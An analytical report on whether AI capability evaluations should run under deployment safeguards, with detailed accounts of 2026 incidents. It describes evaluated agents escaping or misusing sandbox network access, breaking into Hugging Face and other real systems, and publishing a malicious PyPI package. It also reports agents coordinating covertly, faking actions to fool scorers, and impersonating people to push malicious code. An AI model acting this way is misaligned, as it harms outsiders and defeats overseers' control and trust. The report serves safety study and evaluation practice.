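# Should capability evaluations of strong AI agents be run under the same controls as deployment?

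## What a capability evaluation is and what "the same controls" could mean

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do at its best. Developers test their own models before release and also give early access to outside evaluators (companies, government institutes and nonprofits). The tests usually cover abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. A propensity evaluation tests how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union. A model that could write a working cyberattack but nearly always declines to has a high capability for cyberattacks and a low propensity to write them.

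To find out how much a model can do, testers usually remove some of the protections that customers encounter. They switch off filters, sometimes use a version of the model that refuses less, and give it real tools, occasionally with live internet access. In the summer of 2026, several of these tests reached real companies and people, which raised the question of whether such tests should run under the same controls as deployment. As worded, the question has no single answer, because "the same controls" can mean at least three things and "deployment" can mean two.

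### One model in two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a good example because both its deployment and an evaluation of it are documented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers the version that customers get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates advanced AI, and its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber test it ran on the same model.

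Several safeguards apply when a customer asks Sol for help with an attack. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that break its safety policies. It also runs misuse classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block prohibited requests or answers. Some of these track patterns in the model's internal activations while it writes. If the patterns suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until a further check determines whether to block it. A two-tier monitor also scans conversations. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model sorts the answer by category of threat and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI also reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them. Security professionals who verify their identity can get a more permissive configuration, but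 their use is still monitored.

The cyber evaluator tests Sol as an agent, a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. Software called the harness connects the model to those tools and feeds it the task. The agent acts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the model itself often runs outside it. In the set-up that AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes, the harness is also outside and sends the model's commands into the sandbox. The toolkit's guidance classifies isolation along three axes, and a sandbox can be strict on one but loose on another. The axes are which tools the model can use, whether it can break out into the host machine, and which outside networks it can reach.

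Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI uses 63 of them and gives the agent a Linux machine with common attack tools installed. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

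In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, 35 of them with Sol (a run is one attempt by one agent at one task). According to OpenAI's own account of the test (OpenAI, 2026), the prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. It also set out part of the scope (the targets, actions and networks an agent is allowed), listing the range networks as in scope and several named systems as out of scope. It did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet.

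| Control | A customer using GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI testing GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | On | Apparently left in place |
| Misuse classifiers | On; they can pause or block an answer | Cyber classifiers off |
| Prompt | System message with rules on confirming high-risk actions | Instructions for an attack exercise, with a partial scope |
| Identity | Account review, restrictions and bans | AISI's standing as a trusted testing partner |
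| Isolation | Depends on the product and the customer | Virtual machines, separate from AISI's other systems |
| Internet access | Depends on the product and the customer | Open, on purpose |
| Monitoring | Automated, within and across conversations | General security monitoring, not built for the evaluation |
| Stopping | Automatic block; suspension of the account | Staff end the runs after an alert |

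The right-hand column lacks some of the middle column's controls, but it also adds some. AISI had virtual machines and a written task, which most customers don't have. But the two controls that protect strangers on the internet from an agent, the classifiers and the network, were both open at the same time.

Switching off the classifiers is also only one of several ways to reduce safeguards. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic, which develops the models, sometimes goes further and tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. So "the evaluation ran with safeguards off" can refer to a model with safety training or one without it.

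### Why evaluators want the maximum

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the standard argument for testing models with fewer refusals. Safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach, either through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or through a little further training. A test that stops at the first refusal therefore measures the model's tendency to refuse and misses what a determined person could get it to do, so some developers maintain low-refusal models purely for assessment.

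This argument holds only if the safeguards can be broken, as Sol's were. In every round of safeguard testing before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) for cyber tasks. They often took only hours to develop and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

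Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It covers prompts, tools, computing effort and reducing refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluators seeking the upper bound of a capability may have to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. "Full ability" is a slightly misleading term, though, because the Frontier Model Forum ties the effort to what a realistic adversary could manage with available resources, and OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound, since longer runs or different tools might draw out more.

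Developers use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs, whether to release it and whether to keep developing it. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and built its safeguards around those ratings. It kept Sol below the top level, "Critical", partly because the model never produced a complete working attack on its own in a long test against widely used, well-defended software. When its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions (*Safety overview*, 2026).

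If a developer uses an evaluation score to help decide how strong the safeguards must be, testing with the safeguards on could make the reasoning circular. The model could score low because the safeguards worked, and the developer could then conclude that it needs few safeguards.

This does not apply to every test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to approximate real use when the aim is to learn how a model performs in a customer-facing product. When OpenAI hired four private teams to attack Sol's safeguards, it gave them an endpoint that mirrored the product, because safeguards can only be tested while they are in place.

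### Three readings, two comparators

On the most literal reading, "the same controls" means that the *same mechanisms* (refusals, classifiers and the production prompt) stay on during the evaluation. An outsider could easily check this, and Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. But misuse classifiers are designed to block customers who ask for an attack, and in a cyber evaluation the evaluator asks for one. A filter against writing exploits would therefore block attacks on the practice target as well as attacks on bystanders.

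More loosely, "the same controls" could mean the *same level of protection*, so that an evaluator may remove a control if others make up for it. Anthropic takes this approach in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, a written scope in every prompt, and real-time monitoring that ends a run when the agent leaves that scope. Customers don't have these duties because the models they use have the classifiers in place.

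The word "level" is the weak point, because nobody has a scale for comparing a sandbox with a classifier. A workable substitute is to identify, for each removed control, whom it protected and what protects those people now. The AISI test does badly by this standard, because it ran without Sol's cyber classifiers, which protected third parties, among others, and the virtual machines it used protected AISI.

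The remaining reading is the *same process*, meaning that someone with authority approves the configuration, a plan exists for incidents, and someone has the power to stop the run. Releases already work roughly like this. Before GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal safeguards report, and the company then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, agrees on scope and sets stop conditions (events, fixed in advance, that require someone to end a run). A committee can follow this process and still approve a bad configuration, but going without it has risks too. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier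 generations of models, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

"Deployment" can mean external or internal deployment. External deployment is the release of a model to customers or the public, and most discussion assumes this meaning. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. For an agent with a command line and hours to work, internal deployment is often the closer comparison, because developers run agents like that all day. Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents after the fact, puts sandboxes or automatic classifiers around the most autonomous uses, and has automated reviewers check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It also acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Some high-risk tests had real-time monitoring, but in general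 the company reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that evaluation environments "increasingly need to be held to the same security standard" as its other systems. The same post defends running capability evaluations without the release safeguards, because the aim is to measure the underlying model, but adds that this is safe only with appropriate containment. The statement therefore supports the level-of-protection reading, not a requirement to leave every control switched on. The comparison is broad, since Anthropic's other systems include the ones its staff use as well as the ones it sells.

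### Controls inside the measurement and controls around it

Much of the disagreement shrinks once one asks how each control affects the score. Refusals, classifiers and a production system prompt alter what the agent produces, so turning them on or off changes what the test measures. But an agent that sticks to its task should score the same with or without a virtual machine separating it from the rest of the laboratory, alerts on odd network traffic, careful handling of passwords and keys, or a person who can end the run.

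A rough test of a control is whether it would act on a run that stays within scope from start to finish. A cyber classifier would, because the task itself consists of prohibited activity, but a monitor that ends runs when the agent leaves its scope would not, false alarms aside. When such a monitor ends a run, the evaluator loses little, since a flag obtained through someone else's server is poor evidence that the agent could beat the range. Some benchmarks exclude successes achieved by unintended routes. ExploitGym, which asks agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks, counts a success only if a judge confirms that the agent used the intended flaw.

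Two controls are hard to classify as inside or outside the measurement. The first is restricting internet access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model will perform differently on the same assessment depending on whether it has the internet and other tools, so cutting the connection may lower the score of an agent that did nothing wrong. The second is a written boundary in the prompt, such as "do not touch anything outside these networks." In a capability evaluation, this instruction is outside the measurement because it tells the agent where to work without changing its skill. But it would ruin a propensity evaluation that tests whether agents respect boundaries nobody mentioned.

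The need to measure maximum capability is a reason to remove inside controls, but not outside ones. Outside controls take money, time and engineering effort, but an evaluator who skips them cannot give accuracy as the reason.

### Three hard cases

The first example is a biology question set without tools. OpenAI uses a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting involved in making a biological threat. The model only answers questions, so it is hardly an agent, and the sensible comparison is with external deployment, where a customer could type in the same questions. Reading "the same controls" as the same mechanisms is nearly workable here. Sol and the two smaller models in its family refuse some of the questions, so OpenAI also reports what the score would be if every refusal counted as a correct answer. Scored this way, the best of the three models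 reached 84.1%, against an expert baseline of 80%. This gives an upper bound on the score, which is enough for a cautious decision. The method would be useless for a 32-step attack, because counting a refusal as a success doesn't show whether the agent could have finished.

Protection is cheap in this case too. No text on a screen can reach a stranger's server, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, stresses that biological harm still has to pass through materials and laboratories. What needs guarding is the questions, the answers and access to any low-refusal version of the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Sol with the biological content filters off, needed that sort of control far more than it needed a hardened network for its question sets. The process reading comes down to a decision about who gets the unfiltered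 model. (Biology tests do not all look like this. In another of OpenAI's, the model gets a GPU, a programming environment and web search.)

The cyber range with internet access is the opposite case. If "the same controls" meant the same mechanisms as in external deployment, the exercise would become a test of the filters. OpenAI reports that with blocking off, Sol under the company's best automated jailbreak solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of vulnerability problems. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% at first and none after further fixes. Those low rates are a good result for the safeguards, but an evaluator could learn almost nothing about the model from them.

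So the protection has to come from elsewhere, and in AISI's July test it mostly did not. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the range. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. Downloading tools requires access only to certain places, which fine-grained network controls can allow while blocking the rest. AISI already had such controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Working exactly as an attacker would requires the whole internet, so the tests have to give up some realism. CSIS argues that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real environments anyway. As for the process reading, AISI now requires staff to actively justify internet access, which used to be a default.

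Long AI research tasks raise a different problem. In PostTrainBench Lite, one of OpenAI's tests, the agent gets a small open-source language model, one powerful GPU, internet access and five hours to train the model to do better on a benchmark. None of this is prohibited, and the first tier of OpenAI's monitor looks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so an agent training a model would rarely trigger it. An evaluator could leave every customer safeguard on, fully satisfying the same-mechanisms reading, with almost no effect on the score. The agent would still have five hours of internet access with no control suited to that situation.

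The hazard in an AI research evaluation is that the agent takes steps nobody asked for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 does this in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Misuse classifiers are the wrong tool for this hazard. These evaluations should instead be compared with internal deployment, where staff give agents much the same work. Anthropic runs its own coding agents in a sandbox, checks their most autonomous actions and reviews what they did, and similar controls would fit these evaluations with little change. Almost all of these controls are separate from what the evaluation measures. An evaluation run with weaker controls would be less protected than the developer's own routine use of the model.

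## Evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, agents in at least three test set-ups acted against companies or people who had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI ran one on its own research systems, the security company Irregular built another for several developers, and AISI ran a third. The network failed in a different way each time, so "escape" does not accurately describe all three.

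- In a *sandbox escape*, the evaluator closes off the outside world and the agent gets out anyway. This happened at OpenAI.
- In an *accidental connection*, the evaluator believes the environment is closed when it is open. This happened at Irregular.
- In a *permitted connection misused*, the evaluator opens the connection on purpose and the agent uses it for something nobody authorised. This happened at AISI.

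A stronger sandbox might have contained OpenAI's agents, but it would have made no difference at AISI, where the agents never tried to break out and did not need to.

### OpenAI's ExploitGym runs and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack software at full effort. It ran them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, without the classifiers, system prompt and automatic action review that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's later experiments, those protections would have flagged or prevented much of what followed. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

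The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server that fetched and stored copies of public packages. OpenAI chose this arrangement so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public sites directly. The server could reach the internet, however, and many agents used the same server and the same login to it.

Agents began misusing the server during training, well before the July evaluation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first stray file to 20 April. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the server. Four days later another agent, missing a database file it needed, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

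| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes for each other on the package server | – |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | ExploitGym agents gain administrator access to the server | – |
| 27 June | Agents scan the research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
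| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity takes the server down | Responders find the compromise, rebuild the server and report the flaw to its maker |
| 7–8 July | Agents in new runs reach the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |
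| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face discloses a breach; OpenAI contacts it as a customer |
| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders stop the runs |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connects the two incidents, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other systems. On-call staff still advised against stopping the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant.

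So evaluations restarted on a clean server with the same research model. That model had trained during the weeks when agents had the old message board and route to the internet, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Wiping the server therefore probably didn't remove that tendency. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had got past the network controls again.

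Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and agents in several runs inferred that it might hold material about their tasks. Once they could run commands there, they expanded their access from a single component to administrator level across several computing clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed a code change that never went live. They took over a workload belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal, though Modal's own platform was not breached, and used someone's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

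Hugging Face noticed the breach first, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed it three days later. OpenAI's alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about a separate takeover of its own research systems. In one run that day, agents on a different research model had picked up material left by the earlier agents and regained administrator access to the package server. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's internal store. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had captured the flag for its assigned task.

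OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI would have had a harder time working out what its agents had done if Hugging Face had not investigated the break-in and kept good records.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

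OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at its offices over three visits in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

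Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking anything. They did not submit the flags because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed a judge would review their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. The benchmark's design includes such a judge, but OpenAI's configuration had left it out, so the flags would have received full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the missing judge, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

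METR and OpenAI differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many were confident that their task had no solution to steal. The agents' written reasoning supports METR's account but doesn't prove it. If METR is right, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for choosing Hugging Face.

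The board was surprisingly well organised. One agent handed its research notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but teach the group something. When the Hugging Face attack spread, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined because they thought it would help the board and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

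Some agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. When agents explained why, they said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people as well. METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

The attack lost momentum around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Nobody has established why, but METR suspects that an unrelated process killed them. This was luck, because OpenAI's security staff had not yet noticed the attack.

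OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the precursors in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or the handling of its response. METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing beyond the redactions it marks. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and it admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

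A more awkward limit is that people could not read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysing agent described the proposed code change at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious and carried a misleading label.

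These limits affect some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents comes from a simple text search for transcripts that mentioned the board, and the message count comes from a copy of the board. Both should be close. METR estimates that its data covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The account of the agents' goals and how cleverly they cooperated depends much more on Sol's summaries.

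### A misconfigured environment at Irregular

Irregular tests unreleased models for several developers, typically within two or three days and over thousands of simulated attacks. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the main exercise behind the incidents tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular invented the company's name. It usually checks that no real company or website has the same name, but this time it missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the agent internal addresses for the simulated target.

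Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the environment was online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which realised that the environment was online. Claude ran without its classifiers. It did not have to defeat any barrier, so these cases provide no evidence about whether it could have broken out of a sealed sandbox.

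Anthropic started its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the following day. In six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, agents had attacked real organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April, and nobody noticed the attacks for months. Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

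The six runs involved three models, and each behaved differently when the evidence suggested that its targets were real.

**Claude Opus 4.7** made four of the runs, all against the real company with the same name as the fictional target. When it had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later account, it also deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually recognised, in its written reasoning, that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

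**Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

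**An unreleased research model** lost its target, a machine that shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other possible targets and broke into one company's application, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents in somewhat reassuring terms. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and pointed out, with caveats, that the newest model was the one that had stopped. Six weeks later, it took most of this back in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The July account had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and the September assessment tested those statements, mostly by replaying parts of the runs with small changes.

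Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the model's run one at a time, without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It gave up its original plan only when the output included a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

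The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7, the model that had looked worst in July, went ahead with the attack much less often when given hints that nobody had authorised it.

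Anthropic now attributes the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Replays have weaknesses. They begin in the middle of a run, sometimes after the model has already misbehaved, and in the longer ones another Claude model invents the outside world's responses. Still, the company had good reason to prefer its first explanation, which mostly blamed a faulty set-up, and it gave that explanation up because of its own experiments. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is compatible with its new explanation.

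Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while its staff were assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. They came across a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the first search had missed. In one of these runs, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to four incidents across seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic has not yet studied the January case as closely as the other three.

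Other developers used the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. According to OpenAI, the prompt had again stated that there was no internet access. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. When OpenAI published this on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but was still investigating. OpenAI does not say which model or how many runs were involved.

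There is much less evidence about Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a trade-press article, mentions in passing that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. It gives no date, configuration or account of the harm. Irregular says the matching name affected "a few" of its customers but does not name them, so its post neither confirms nor rules out cases at other developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

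Irregular's description also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's. Irregular says that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the later disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. That explains the incident involving the company with the matching name, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A badly chosen name also does not explain a malicious package on PyPI, and the cause common to the incidents was the open internet connection.

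Irregular puts the frequency of these incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's original count works out at about one run in 23,500. Readers can learn little from these figures about how a model behaves once it is on the internet, because most agents presumably finished or failed their task without looking outside the simulation. The incidents usually happened late in a run, after hundreds of steps. An evaluator that runs many thousands of simulations should expect to see some incidents even at these low rates.

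### AISI's range with open internet access

In a July test, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one, with classifiers off and internet access deliberately open. Investigators later catalogued 19 actions outside the permitted scope. AISI gives the totals for the two models responsible, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
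|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, and Sol in about 3%. These were not independent trials, because an open connection lets one run contaminate the next, so ten affected runs do not represent ten separate decisions to misbehave. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed these instructions. In Sol's one out-of-scope run, the agent used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

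In the most serious episode, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Elsewhere it planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

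The agent found deception as one way to solve the range, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but others behaved this way even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Sol's two actions were milder. In one, according to OpenAI, the agent used the borrowed credential to check whether a machine in the range was contacting outside services, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered accounts with outside providers. In the other, it made a server with attack code for the range reachable from the public internet. The setup did not work, and there is no sign that any real system contacted the server.

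AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges some limited effects. This is partly because other people were careful. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

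The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began checking within minutes and found the proposed code change on GitHub. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but by then an agent had been approaching strangers for up to three days. OpenAI learned on 3 August that one of its models was involved, a day before the incident became public.

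### Overlaps between the cases and gaps in the record

In May, some of OpenAI's training tasks had controlled web access through a separate service. OpenAI reports that on 26 May agents used that service and a handful of exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and set up a relay to other websites. This was a different kind of failure from the sandbox escape about six weeks later, because the agents misused a connection they were permitted to use. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents are linked.

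Mythos 5 appears in two of the groups. In Irregular's exercise, the prompt wrongly told the model it had no internet access, while AISI gave it access deliberately. The model acted against outsiders both times, so the false statement cannot be the whole explanation, although it may have made the behavior worse at Irregular. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

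METR agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods in question. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, with an initial term of eight weeks that the two could extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which three METR authors published in October, is separate work based solely on Anthropic's internal August risk report. AISI also intends to have METR review its case, but had not settled the scope when it disclosed the incident. Until those reviews come out, the only detailed accounts of the Irregular and AISI cases are by organisations that ran the tests or supplied the models.

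The list of incidents is probably incomplete. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. An evaluator that has not reviewed its past transcripts cannot know whether it belongs on the list. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. OpenAI's published record may also be incomplete. The Next Web reports that researchers have accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

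## The argument that evaluation is the riskiest phase

After the incidents of 2026, evaluation can look like the most dangerous stage in a model's life. The argument for that view has five premises:

1. Evaluators remove protective layers that customers' versions of the model have.
2. They ask the agent to do harmful things, and they give it real tools.
3. They launch a great many runs, and the agents are persistent.
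4. Nobody yet knows what the model can do.
5. Staff watch the runs less closely than they watch deployed use.

These premises could support the claim that a single evaluation run is riskier than a single session with the deployed model, or the broader claim that evaluation as a phase is riskier than training, internal deployment or external deployment. For cyber tests, they make a good case for the claim about single runs. The claim about the whole phase also depends on how many runs and sessions each phase has and how bad the failures are, which the premises don't cover.

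### How well the premises hold up

Losing a protective layer matters most when few others remain. After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several. If two independent layers each fail once in a hundred runs, both fail in the same run once in ten thousand, so removing one makes failures a hundred times as common.

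Evaluators do add their own protections. Anthropic runs its cyber evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protects Anthropic and its customers but not other people on the internet. A more serious objection is that evaluations are not alone in lacking customer safeguards. Training runs often lack them too, according to OpenAI, and Anthropic lets some partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The lack of safeguards therefore separates evaluation from ordinary customer use, but not from training or some kinds of deployment.

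In a cyber test, evaluators also tell the agent directly to do the harmful act. Anthropic describes a capture-the-flag exercise as "by design an instruction to attack an external system". The agent can hurt someone just by picking the wrong target, whereas the same mistake in a spreadsheet task would mean editing the wrong spreadsheet.

But OpenAI's agents also broke rules on harmless tasks besides the blocked spreadsheet task in May. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original and copied it. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which its interface did not allow, so it gained administrator rights and changed the time anyway. OpenAI found that both agents earned a reward. These tasks, like the impossible ones in ExploitGym, put an obstacle in the agent's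 way. A harmful assignment probably increases the severity of failures more than their frequency, because an agent that has spent hours writing attacks already has working ones when it breaks a rule.

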